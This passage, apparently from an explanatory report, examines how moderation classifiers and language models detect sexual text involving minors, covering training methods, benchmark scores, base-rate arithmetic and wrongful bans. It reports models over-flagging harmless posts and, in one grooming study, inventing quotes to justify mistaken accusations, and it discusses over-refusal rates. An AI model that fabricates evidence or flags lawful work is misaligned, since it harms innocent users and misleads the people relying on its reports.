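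The published definition of S3 is only four words long and doesn't settle whether Bea, the childlike 22-year-old, counts as a minor. The classifier learned whichever answer the people labelling the data usually gave for such characters.

#### Getting the labels right

OpenAI found that vague instructions made annotators (the people who label texts) rely on their own judgment, and that the model learned poorly from the resulting inconsistent labels. The company held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases and rewrote the instructions with more examples.

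It also had to find a sensible way to check the annotators' work. Comparing their labels with an auditor's on random texts is nearly useless for a rare category. Only 0.24% of random texts were S3, so an annotator who never once applied the label would still agree with a perfect auditor 99.76% of the time. Instead, auditors looked at ten texts per category that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the model had scored above 50%. They then calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a single figure:

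F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An annotator who never applied the label would have a recall of zero, and so an F1 of zero.

To find labelling errors that the audits had missed, OpenAI split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Auditors then sampled the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the texts where the prediction and label differed.

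#### Letting the model choose what people label

Annotators also have to read many texts to find rare violations. In a batch of 2,000 random texts from OpenAI's services, they would find about five examples of S3. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps select the texts that people label next. OpenAI selected some texts at random, some because they had high scores for one of the categories, and some because their scores were near 0.5, where the model was least certain.

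Of the texts selected this way, 2.42% were S3, or about 48 in a batch of 2,000. This tenfold increase was the smallest among the eight categories (the largest was 22-fold), but it still saved a lot of work.

Active learning can also correct over-reliance on a cue. If the model wrongly gives the teacher's story a high score, the story is more likely to reach an annotator, who labels it as not violating S3. The next model can then learn from this counterexample. Active learning works less well for misses, because a violation that resembles nothing in the training data gets a low score and will probably reach an annotator only through the random part of the selection.

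#### What the S3 scores mean

The study measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold on the texts' scores falls. The area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

For example, suppose three of ten texts break the rule, and they come first, second and fifth when sorted by score. The precision at each violation is the share of texts up to that point that break the rule: 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which average about 0.87. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the same as the base rate, which is close to zero for a rare category.

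Markov and colleagues trained models on three collections of data and tested them on text from OpenAI's services. They also tried domain adversarial training, which uses unlabelled text from those services to make the model rely less on features that only distinguish one source of text from another. The table shows the areas for S3, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Ordinary training | With domain adversarial training |
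|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.592 | 0.759 |
| The same, plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| The same again, plus 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's services | 0.911 | 0.936 |

In the top row, domain adversarial training raised the result from 0.592 to 0.759 without new labels, so a good part of the original problem can't have been a lack of examples involving children. The model had apparently learned features of the public datasets that didn't carry over to the texts of OpenAI's users, which were usually much longer.

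The synthetic examples helped about as much, but the paper describes them mainly as a remedy for bias against demographic groups and doesn't explain what in them improved the S3 result. Adding labelled examples from real use then improved the result much further, as one would expect if lawful texts from the same users taught the model which cues were unreliable.

Synthetic data doesn't always help, though. OpenAI also generated examples in bulk and labelled them automatically by what it had asked the generator to write. Adding these to a large set of well-labelled examples made the model worse.

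An area of 0.911 measures how well the classifier ranks texts, not the percentage of flags that were correct (precision) or of violations that it caught (recall). Both of those depend on the threshold. The figure may be imprecise. The test set had about 5,500 texts, and the paper doesn't report how many were S3. If the share was the same as in the random sample, there were only about 13, and one badly ranked text could have changed the result noticeably.

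In the final row of ordinary training, S3 had the second-highest area of the eight categories, far above harassment at 0.453, possibly because most of the violations stated or strongly implied a young age. If so, we can learn little from the result about characters like Bea. The released model scored 0.764 for S3 on a separate test set of public texts, but areas from test sets with different base rates aren't directly comparable.

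### Deleting words to see which ones matter

A classifier can score well while relying on poor evidence. Markov and colleagues noticed that their model might treat the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful by itself. The phrase occurred in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, so a model that used only the phrase would have been right on 81% of those examples. One of the four harmless examples warned that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail.

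To look for such phrases systematically, they took high-scoring texts and had a program delete one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until the score fell below 0.8. The tokens left near the end were enough to keep the score high. For example, if a classifier wrongly flagged a chapter about the teacher, the program might delete the mentions of her husband, her mortgage and her thirty pupils and leave only "Daddy" and "spelling".

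On average, deletion reduced a text from 722.3 characters to 15.9, or about three words. The researchers compared the remaining words with keyword rules and other companies' classifiers, and estimated that about 97% of them were unsafe. They checked the other 3% by hand and found, among other things, that full stops had some effect on the model's output. These figures cover all the study's categories together. The paper has no separate word analysis for S3, so it doesn't show which words raised that score.

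The paper treats the 97% as a sign that the model was usually picking up the correct features. That is fair, but a text can contain unsafe words and still be safe. A model that keeps its high score when only three words remain may also have given no weight to the sentence in which a novelist, a nurse or a newspaper explained them. Deletion shows which words are *sufficient* for a high score, but not whether the model would have lowered the score if the surrounding text had given an innocent explanation. The leftover fragments are also unlike anything people write, so the model's scores for them may not reflect how it treats ordinary prose.

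Separately from the deletion test, the paper's limitations section reports that the word "her" could raise the model's score for sexual content. It attributes this kind of bias to training data from the internet, but doesn't report how much the score rose or whether "her" also affected S3. A classifier can unintentionally learn a cue that nobody would put on a list of forbidden words, and if that cue is "her", nearly every story about a woman starts with a slightly higher score. Templates with balanced examples reduced such biases but didn't remove them.

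### Contrasting pairs

The obvious remedy is to add training examples that contain the misleading word but have a different label. In the study's hate-speech example, OpenAI started from a template like "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was an ethnic group, but harmless if it was an object, such as a black blanket. Since the label no longer depended on "selfish" or "black" alone, the model did better if it learned to respond to the combination of an insult and a group of people. After OpenAI added the 69,000 synthetic examples, the area for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

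The same method works for family words, and the sentences don't have to be about sex. For example, a classifier might have to estimate whether a speaker is a child.

| | A child is speaking | An adult is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| With a family word | "Daddy, my teacher says I can be a sheep in the play." | "Daddy, my landlord says I can paint the kitchen." |
| Without one | "Leo, my teacher says I can be a sheep in the play." | "Leo, my landlord says I can paint the kitchen." |

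If 90 of the 100 training texts with "Daddy" have a child speaker, a classifier can be right 90% of the time using that word alone, and further training does little to teach it other cues. Adding 80 texts in which an adult says "Daddy" makes the numbers equal, so the word alone gives the right answer only half the time. The classifier then has to use other details in the text, such as a mention of a landlord or a school play.

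Correcting one shortcut can introduce another. In the table's four sentences, "my teacher" occurs only with a child speaker, so a classifier trained on many sentences like these would misclassify a pensioner's sentence such as "My teacher says my Spanish is improving". OpenAI found that its model could respond to a sentence's format instead of its meaning. The model also gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

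Some developers add only the harmless half of the pair. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) had a language model write innocent requests containing alarming words, such as one about a programmer who "killed the hanging process". They report that training on these requests reduces false positives. This is sensible when the training set already contains plenty of real threats, but without them the classifier might learn to treat "killed" as a sign that a text is harmless.

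Developers can also overcorrect. In ordinary family messages, most people who write "Daddy" may well be children, so a classifier that has learned to ignore the word loses useful evidence. The pairs should therefore resemble the texts the classifier will judge, and developers still need to test it on texts they didn't write.

A simple check is to replace "Daddy" with a name in many lawful texts and compare the scores. If the average falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the word accounted for three quarters of the original score. Unlike deletion, replacement leaves a normal sentence.

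### A language model that applies a written policy

Retraining a classifier each time the rules change is slow, so many developers now put the rules into the model's input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic procedure. The developer combines an instruction, the policy and the text under review. The model estimates the probability that the text violates the policy, and the system compares this probability with a threshold.

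A cue can now come from the policy itself. A platform could include a sentence such as "A family word does not by itself show that a character is a child", and a model that followed it would pass the teacher's story. Where the policy leaves something out, the model relies on what it learned in training. If the policy were OpenAI's four-word definition of S3, for example, the model's treatment of Bea would depend on that training. False positives can therefore come from a carelessly drafted policy, or from a model that associates "Daddy" with children so strongly that it gives too little weight to the policy.

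*LPG* (2026) describes this second problem in models that reason freely before they answer. These models tend to skim the policy and rely on what their earlier safety training taught them to consider harmful. The paper proposes a fixed sequence in which the model analyses the intent behind a text, picks out the relevant rules, and checks each one before giving a verdict.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) tried to correct over-reliance on cues during training. Contrasting pairs keep a word the same and change the text around it, whereas *CoPE* kept the whole text the same and changed the policy. For example, one version of a hate-speech policy might forbid subtle insults and another only threats of violence, so the same insult would violate the first but not the second. Because the insult is identical in both cases, a model has to use the policy to label both correctly.

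This only works if the policies are clear. To test a policy's clarity, the developers asked a language model to reword it without changing its meaning, had a moderation tool label the same texts under both versions, and examined the texts whose labels differed. They revised the wording until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

Anyone writing a rule about fictional minors could use the same test, and the parts about portrayal would probably be the least likely to pass. CoPE's developers deliberately avoided policies that require subjective interpretation or guesses about an author's intentions. A rule that only considers stated ages would pass easily, but it would also allow every character like Bea.

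### How well policy-reading models work

CoPE had a precision of 96% and a recall of 83% on its makers' test of sexual content. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o had a similar precision but a recall of 72%, and Llama Guard 3, which uses fixed categories, had a precision of 100% but a recall of 43%. CoPE's makers ran this test on their own data, with labels produced by the same procedure as the training labels, which may have favoured their model.

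In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models that read a written policy and label text according to it. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that they labelled 46.3% and 43.6% of texts correctly under several policies at once, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models they were based on. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right, so the scores are lower than they would be for individual policies. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only about 47% of the time if the errors were independent.

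Both models had an F1 of 82.9% on the public test data from the 2022 study. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* lists 82.5% on what seems to be the same data.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models, which also take a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a compromise the company uses for subjects such as biology and self-harm, in which a small, fast classifier selects texts and a policy-reading model examines only those. Like human review, this second step can clear the teacher's story after a false alarm but can't correct a miss.

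Asking a model to explain its reasoning doesn't necessarily improve its classifications. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model that can apply a custom policy with or without written reasoning. Its average F1 on two custom-policy tests was 0.85 either way. The explanation may still help a reviewer see which cue the model relied on, if it reflects how the model made its decision.

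#### Instructions or examples?

A platform can give a model its rules or show it past decisions. In September 2026, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they had labelled themselves. To test instructions, they gave the models a short definition of each label, then added Bluesky's reasons, detailed rules, or both. To test examples, they showed the models ten past violations per label and ten safe posts.

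On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples, while Bluesky's own moderation had an F1 of 0.22. Only 27 of the posts were unsafe, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is too small to be meaningful. Using examples also took much longer than using instructions, more than six times as long for open models.

The models flagged far too much when given only the definitions. Detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. This suggests that a platform worried about false positives should write down the lawful uses of a cue as well as the forbidden ones.

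The examples that most resembled the post under review worked worst. All of them were posts that Bluesky had moderated, while the safe examples came from organizations such as universities and news outlets. The model therefore had similar examples of violations but no similar examples of acceptable posts, which may be why it flagged too much.

Models built for safety also flagged too many posts. Llama Guard 4 flagged about 15% of 1,000 harmless posts from organizations using its own categories, and about 4% using Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it came from flagged about 2%. Shieldstral, a newer safety model that accepts custom policies, flagged a third of the random posts. It caught nearly all the unsafe posts, but just 7% of the posts it flagged were unsafe.

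#### Repeating a definition without applying it

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Like "Daddy", these slurs can mean opposite things depending on who is speaking to whom. They tested eight models and an older moderation service on 300 posts, each labelled by at least five people from the relevant community. The systems agreed poorly with these labels, and one model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use.

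They then gave the models that accept instructions an explicit definition of reclaimed and derogatory use. Several improved, but two got worse. The definition changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The explanations used words from the definition whichever label the model chose, so an explanation could mention pride and group identity even when the model labeled the post derogatory. A moderation model might likewise write that "Daddy" doesn't prove anything about age and still flag the teacher.

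A sentence declaring reclaimed language acceptable lowered ShieldGemma's scores for reclaimed posts by 0.13 on average, but it also lowered its scores for derogatory posts by 0.06. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because the model had been flagging too much and now flagged less. A platform that added a sentence about family words could see the same improvement, but it would need to check how many more violations its model was missing.

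### Few of these tests involve minors

Most of this newer evidence comes from hate speech, ordinary adult content and other subjects, and it may not carry over.

| Work | What the main results cover | Separate score for labelling sexual text about minors? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues | Eight categories, including S3 | Yes |
| Chakrabarti and colleagues | Seven areas, including sexual content | No |
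| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard report | Several policies at once, the 2022 data and a set of chatbot queries | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Averages over several safety tests | No |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Nine Bluesky labels and "other unsafe" | No |
| Chance and Chang | Three reclaimed slurs | No |

Two of the entries are easy to misread. Bluesky's guidelines forbid sexualizing minors, and Majumdar and colleagues included this rule in the longer instructions, but none of the nine labels covers it. OpenAI's report gives scores for sexual/minors, including 0.945 and 0.967 on its harder test. These scores measure how often the models avoid writing forbidden material when used as chatbots, which isn't their intended use. A model that refuses to write such material may still fail to recognize it in someone else's story.

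The gap is understandable. Singh and colleagues mention that examples of some categories of harm are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write, and sexual text about minors is probably all three. But researchers could test much of what matters without such text. They could publish a few thousand ordinary sentences about school plays, landlords and spelling tests, have each model estimate the speaker's age, and count how often a single word changes the estimate.

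## How often detection errs in each direction

A classifier that rarely misjudges ordinary sentences in such a test could still produce more false flags than correct ones on a large service, because almost none of the texts there sexualize a child.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

At the 0.24% base rate from OpenAI's 2022 study, 2,400 of 1,000,000 texts would break the rule and 997,600 wouldn't. A classifier with an assumed recall of 95% would flag 2,280 of the violations and miss 120. The false-positive rates in the table are also assumptions.

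| Assumed false-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,280 | 9,976 | About 19% |
| 0.23% | 2,280 | 2,294 | About 50% |
| 0.1% | 2,280 | 998 | About 70% |
| 0.025% | 2,280 | 249 | About 90% |

If a classifier catches nearly all violations and its false-positive rate equals the base rate of violations, about half of its flags are wrong. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, this classifier could wrongly flag only one lawful text in 4,000.

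Recall affects precision much less. If recall fell from 95% to 80% while the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, the classifier would miss 480 violations instead of 120, but its precision would fall only from 19% to 16%. Moderators who read only flagged texts would hardly notice the difference.

Misses are also hard to find. In this example, about one in 8,000 texts that the classifier passed is a violation, so a reviewer who read 500 of them at random each day would find a violation roughly every 16 days.

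The overall false-positive rate can also be misleading, since most of the million texts have nothing to do with sex. In OpenAI's sample, 1.49% of texts were sexual, which leaves about 12,500 lawful sexual texts per million after subtracting the violations. If all 998 wrong flags in the third row fell on these, the classifier would flag 8% of lawful erotica. Some would fall on texts by parents and teachers instead, so 8% is an upper limit. But a company could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1% while the rate for its erotica writers was closer to 8%.

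### Moderation services on sexual posts

Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, tested several systems on posts from the social network X. At least three people labelled each post for six kinds of sensitive content, including sexually explicit material. The table gives some of the F1 scores for the sexually explicit category, in percent.

| System | F1 for sexual posts |
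|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), trained on posts from the same collection | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o, given instructions only | 84.0 |
| Google's Perspective | 81.0 |
| Meta's Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73.0 |

The first system had an advantage because it was trained on the same annotators' labels. The annotators also disagreed often, with an agreement score of 0.49 across all categories, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of the systems' errors may therefore be reasonable answers to unclear cases. The systems are also old.

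An F1 score doesn't show which of the two errors a system tends to make. A classifier with 100% recall and 60% precision has an F1 of 75%, and so does one with 60% recall and 100% precision. Two in five of the first classifier's flags would be wrong, while the second would flag no innocent authors but miss two in five violations.

Another reason the table can't show how often detection errs on minors is that Antypas and colleagues counted three Llama Guard 2 categories as "sexually explicit": sexual content, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation. If the model flagged a sexual post about two adults as child exploitation, the most serious false positive this kind of system can make, the result counted as correct.

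Combining the categories can also conceal misses. About 16% of the sexual texts in OpenAI's sample involved minors. On such a sample, a classifier that caught every sexual text about adults and none involving minors would still have a recall of about 84% for sexual content as a whole.

Evidence about fiction is scarcer still. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial services that focuses on hate speech, cites a study in which OpenAI's moderation system flagged a substantial share of television plot summaries, with some genres flagged more often than others. Broadcasters had already shown these programmes, so most of the flags were presumably unnecessary, assuming summaries should be allowed to describe the plot.

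### An audit that counted both errors

Tuzhykov's audit measured errors in both directions, but its six categories cover kinds of fraud, gambling harm and bullying, not sexualized minors. On 1,410 English texts, the commercial service it tested flagged 88.6% of the harmful ones and 1.3% of the harmless ones. A contractor hired by the vendor paid for the audit, but the vendor could only correct factual errors in the manuscript.

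Most of the harmless texts were designed to be hard to classify. Some were legitimate messages on the same topic as a harmful one. For others, called minimal-edit contrasts, Tuzhykov had a language model remove everything harmful from a harmful text but keep the opening, the sender and most of the words.

| Harmless texts, all languages | Wrong flags | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-edit contrasts | 10 of 171 | 5.8% |
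| Legitimate messages on the same topic | 8 of 624 | 1.3% |
| Educational or protective texts | 0 of 133 | 0% |
| Victims' accounts of past incidents | 0 of 126 | 0% |
| Unrelated everyday messages | 0 of 99 | 0% |

The zeros are encouraging for anyone worried that moderation will wrongly flag teachers and survivors, but they come from texts about scams and bullying. An account of childhood sexual abuse shares much more of its vocabulary with a violation than an account of a past scam does.

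Finding no false positives in a small test also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. In three of the six categories, the service made no wrong flags on English text, but each category had only 115 to 118 harmless texts. According to Tuzhykov, the true false-positive rate there could still be 3.2%, which is 32 times the rate at which the classifier in the million-text example reached a precision of 70%. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with reasonable confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 lawful texts with no wrong flags, because a classifier with that rate would wrongly flag none of them only about 5% of the time.

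The miss rate depended heavily on who was speaking. The service flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators and 89.9% of victims' accounts of ongoing harm, but only 63.6% of reports by a third party, such as a friend. The audit's main runs didn't use the special settings the vendor offers for channels that receive reports. A platform that overlooked those settings could miss more than a third of third-party reports.

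Language models wrote all the test texts, and recall varied by model. It was 93.6% on texts by Claude and 89.5% on texts by Gemini, the two models that wrote nearly all of them. On a small control set by a third model, Qwen, the service caught 19 of 28 harmful texts (67.9%). With so few texts, the lower figure could partly be due to chance, but it suggests that the main results overstate the service's recall. The service also gave inconsistent decisions on 3.2% of the texts across three identical runs, so a story near the threshold may be flagged on one run and passed on another.

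### One general cause of misses

A system that has learned the usual vocabulary of a category can fail when the meaning depends on the whole text. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found signs of this in AutoMod, the automatic filter of the streaming site Twitch. Of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed, 89.8% contained no swear words, though this figure would mean less if almost all the hateful messages lacked them. On another dataset, where AutoMod made more false positives, nearly 73% of the wrongly flagged messages contained swear words. We would expect both errors from a filter that reacts mainly to swear words.

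Tuzhykov found smaller differences in the same direction. Recall was 93.6% on openly harmful texts and 88.2% on subtle ones. It was 92.7% on single messages and 87.7% on conversations, which require combining several turns. The false-positive rate was also higher on conversations, at 3.1% compared with 1.0% on single messages. Changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once, so the system would have to get better at interpreting conversations.

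In sexual content about minors, a character's apparent age often depends on the whole text, as it did in the Mastrosa case. Recall is therefore probably lower when a text conveys a young age only through its portrayal of the character than when it states the age. The size of that gap is unknown, and a single recall figure for the category would hide it if most of the test texts stated an age.

### Grooming detection asks about a relationship

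Grooming detection examines how one person in a conversation treats another. It may need to flag messages that contain nothing sexual, because early grooming can look like friendship. Detecting a sexualized character is a different task, because the text may be a story written by one person that involves no real child. A system can be good at one task and poor at the other.

PAN-2012, a 2012 competition to identify sexual predators in chat logs, shows why results on one detection task don't transfer to another. The organizers reportedly included sexual chat between adults among the negative examples, which was sensible because an entrant could otherwise have done well by flagging anything sexual. But the negative examples also include explicit chats between people who both said they were under 18. Those chats are correctly labeled "no predator", yet a classifier for sexual content involving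 minors should flag them. Anyone who used the PAN-2012 labels to evaluate such a classifier would count these correct flags as false positives.

Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, took some of their material from that part of the collection to study how often language models find grooming where there is none. They chose eight chat excerpts, four between adults and four between minors, and half of each group was sexually explicit. They asked six models whether each participant was "at risk" and, separately, whether the participant was at risk of online grooming. They also asked two questions seeking advice. They asked every question ten times and collected 3,840 answers.

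Each assessment received a score from +2, for an answer that found no risk of grooming and gave good evidence, to −2, for one that found definite grooming and gave harmful reasons, with 0 for an inconclusive answer. The table averages the scores over both participants and both explicit chats between consenting adults.

| Model | Asked about risk in general | Asked about online grooming |
|---|---|---|
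| ChatGPT 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.6 | −0.2 |

All six models did worse when the question mentioned grooming. The chats were identical, so the question alone made the models more likely to flag them. Asking a language model "Does this text sexualize a minor?" probably has some of the same effect, though the study didn't test that question.

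The models' explanations are more worrying than the averages. Although the question identified both participants in these chats as adults, Claude 3 Opus's explanations sometimes described an adult making advances to a minor. The excerpts were consensual role-play between a dominant and a submissive partner, and most models were more likely to report grooming when the question was about the submissive partner. The models may have treated submissiveness as a sign of youth, another cue that many adults share. LLaMA 2 and Mistral also misidentified the ages of some of the younger participants.

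Models treated even harmless chats between minors as suspicious. Claude 3 Opus interpreted a girl's liking for Justin Bieber's music as a sign that she sought male approval, and in other chats it sometimes named a different participant as the predator from one run to the next. Several models quoted or described things that nobody in the chat had said, more often when justifying a mistaken finding.

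The results need some caution. Eight excerpts are a very small sample, even when each is tested many times, and the scores aren't false-positive rates. Prosser and Edwards couldn't verify the participants' ages. Their view that an explicit chat between a 17-year-old and a 14-year-old involves no grooming is also open to dispute, so some of the lowest scores may partly reflect a disagreement about definitions. All six models are long out of date. None of the chats involved grooming according to the study's labels, so a model that never found grooming would have earned a perfect score. The study therefore doesn't measure how many real cases the same models would have missed.

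### What Anthropic reports about its chatbots

AI companies publish a system card for each major model, with its results from safety tests. These tests measure how a chatbot responds to requests, so fulfilling a harmful request is the equivalent of a miss, and refusing a harmless one, called an over-refusal, is the equivalent of a false positive.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes child-safety results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5 and says the model rarely refused benign requests. In July, Anthropic had described Opus 5's child-safety performance as comparable to that of Opus 4.8. These comparisons don't give error rates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the card for two models released in June, reports "room for improvement in some areas of child safety" and says that changes to the instructions on the claude.ai website largely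 addressed the problems. Developers who use the models without those instructions might therefore see different results.

Overall rates are easier to find. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for single requests:

| Model | Harmless responses to violating requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |
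| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |

Mythos Preview looks slightly worse than Opus 4.6 in one direction and much better in the other. Nearly all of the decline in the first column came from a new category of requests about illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5% of the time. Those failures lowered Mythos Preview's average by less than 1.5 percentage points.

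A similar problem could exist despite the 0.06% figure if the few wrong refusals were mostly of requests that contain a family word or mention a school. The same card merged grooming and sexualization into one child-safety evaluation, so a separate score for that evaluation would still mix the two tasks.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with new classifiers for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, it openly put avoiding misses ahead of avoiding false positives so that it could release the model sooner, and said it would improve precision afterwards. That choice is defensible when the classifier usually passes a flagged request to another model, but it would be much harder to defend if the classifier reported people to the police.

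### Why outsiders know so little

To measure recall, a tester needs texts that break the rule, which the law restricts in many places. A researcher in Sydney who wrote realistic examples would risk the same charges as Mastrosa. Canadian law has a defence for scientific work, but a university might not want to test it in court. A published collection could also serve as erotica for the people whose writing it was meant to help detect.

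Companies have real examples but rarely share them, because they are users' private writing and may be evidence of crimes. Commercial secrecy also limits what is published, even on milder subjects. Tuzhykov published the fraud and bullying texts but not the service's answer to each one, which the vendor treats as confidential. The vendor's own documentation covered a different version of the model, included no third-party results and did not quantify the false-positive rate on harmless text.

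Published benchmarks usually test something other than the detection of sexualized minors. *Lost in Moderation* notes that research on commercial moderation services is limited and concentrates on Perspective and on OpenAI's filters for hate speech. Benchmarks that include sexual content may combine adults and children, as Antypas and colleagues did. This is harmless for a platform that bans all sexual posts, but it becomes a problem when someone cites the combined score as evidence about child protection.

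### A test that counts errors cue by cue

Much of the missing evidence could come from lawful texts alone, because they are enough to measure false positives. A tester could collect lawful texts that contain each cue and pair each text with a version that lacks it.

| Cue | Lawful texts with the cue | Paired version |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age under 18 | News reports, advice for parents, novels in which a child is elsewhere during the love scenes | The same text with no child's age |
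| Childlike speech | Affectionate talk between spouses | The same conversation in ordinary speech |
| Family word | Love stories in which one adult calls another "Daddy" | The same story with a first name |
| School setting | Romances between teachers | The same romance in an office |
| Small stature | Love stories about adults with achondroplasia | The same story without the character's height |

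The difference between the two false-positive rates in each row would show how many errors the cue causes, which an average over the whole collection can't do. The tester should also include texts with several cues, and write down before the test how the rule treats unclear cases. The results should have a separate line for characters like Bea, whose stated age and portrayal conflict. Tuzhykov did something similar with victims' disclosures, so that readers who would have labelled them differently could recalculate the figures.

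The pairs must be written carefully. When Tuzhykov first had Gemini turn harmful messages into harmless ones, an automatic judge found that 38 of its 71 rewrites were still harmful, compared with 4 of 90 by Claude. Tuzhykov had the faulty ones rewritten. Without this check, a tester would have counted correct flags as false positives. At least two people should agree on each label, and some of the texts should come from human authors, including the small and disabled adults whom a filter is most likely to misjudge.

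Measuring recall requires the cooperation of someone who may lawfully hold violations, such as a company's child-safety team. That team could run the classifier on confirmed cases and publish only the rates, with separate figures for texts that state a young age and texts that convey it through the portrayal. Most of the violations in a company's files are there because its classifier flagged them, so testing it on those would give a very high but almost meaningless recall. Cases that reached the company through users' reports or the police would give a more accurate figure.

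The tester should report the system's version, the threshold in use and the base rate in the platform's traffic, so that readers can calculate the precision. The tester should also keep part of the collection private, because a developer could train a classifier on the published part and raise its score without making it any better on other texts. With 3,000 lawful texts for each of the five cues and a paired version of each text, the false-positive half of the test would need 30,000 texts. The tester could legally send all of them to any outside auditor who wanted to repeat that half.

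## What each error costs, and what should follow a flag

An auditor could use those 30,000 texts to measure how often a classifier is wrong, but not to decide how many wrong flags a company should accept. That depends on how much harm each error does, and the harm from a false positive depends heavily on what the company does next. A novelist loses a few minutes if a chatbot declines to write one scene, but may need a lawyer if their name goes to the police.

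### The case for flagging readily

The advice in OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, a help page for people trying out its models, is that "it's better to catch too much than miss a genuinely unsafe response". For sexual text that may involve a child, the full argument goes roughly like this:

1. A miss can be far worse than a false positive, because a child may go on being abused.
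2. A moderation system can't verify anyone's age or motives, so it can't rule out the worst explanation.
3. A refusal costs an adult little.
4. The threshold should therefore be low.

The first premise is clearly true of texts that involve real children. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year and passed more than 53,000 to the police as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. About 1.4 million reports concerned online enticement, which can consist entirely of messages. In more than 800 of those, an offender had travelled to meet a child. Missing such a conversation may remove the only chance to prevent the meeting.

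When a story's characters are invented, there is no child to rescue, so missing the story does less direct harm. But an abuser might show it to a child to make abuse seem normal, or might be writing about a real child under another name. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* also describes users who upload abuse images as part of a fictional role-play, but a company can look for those images without treating every story as a sign of them. The company also has its own reason to refuse, since its model would be writing the text. A miss in fiction is still bad, but the difference in harm between a miss and a false positive is much smaller than it is for messages to a real child.

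It is also true that a moderation system can't confirm a user's innocence, but it can't confirm their guilt either. That uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions that have little downside, but not to do something drastic.

The third premise usually holds for a single love scene, but it is weaker for a survivor who wants help putting an experience into words, or for a writer whose own body or marriage keeps setting off the filter. The premise is also about refusals, while the conclusion is about flags. The argument works quite well if a flag only ever leads to a refusal, but if a flag can also lead to a suspension or a police report, the argument needs another premise about the harm those cause.

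### Mistaken bans

In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly suspended their accounts, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC, which covered the complaints in *Angry, confused and worried about police*, and over 36,000 signed a petition. Meta admitted an error affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem.

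One of the users was a former teacher from London, whom the article calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May under the child-exploitation rule. He spent a month appealing, and in June a human moderator apparently checked the case and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologized. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, Instagram banned him again, and Facebook did too. Facebook lifted its ban two days later. Ryan told the BBC that he felt isolated and worried that the police would come to his door.

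Meta didn't tell these users which post had prompted the accusation, so nobody outside the company can say whether a classifier misclassified a text or a photograph, or reacted to something else, such as whom the user had been messaging. The cases show the harm a wrong accusation does, but they aren't evidence about any particular text filter.

People who favour a low threshold can argue that an adult who is using an account to approach children can do a lot of harm in the month that a careful investigation might take. They can also point out that complaints are few compared with removals. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and imagery relating to children, and the 500 complaints to the BBC would be less than 0.1% of that number. This comparison is too favourable to Meta, because the two figures don't cover the same accounts and most people who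 lose an account don't write to the BBC, although some of the 500 had lost theirs for unrelated reasons.

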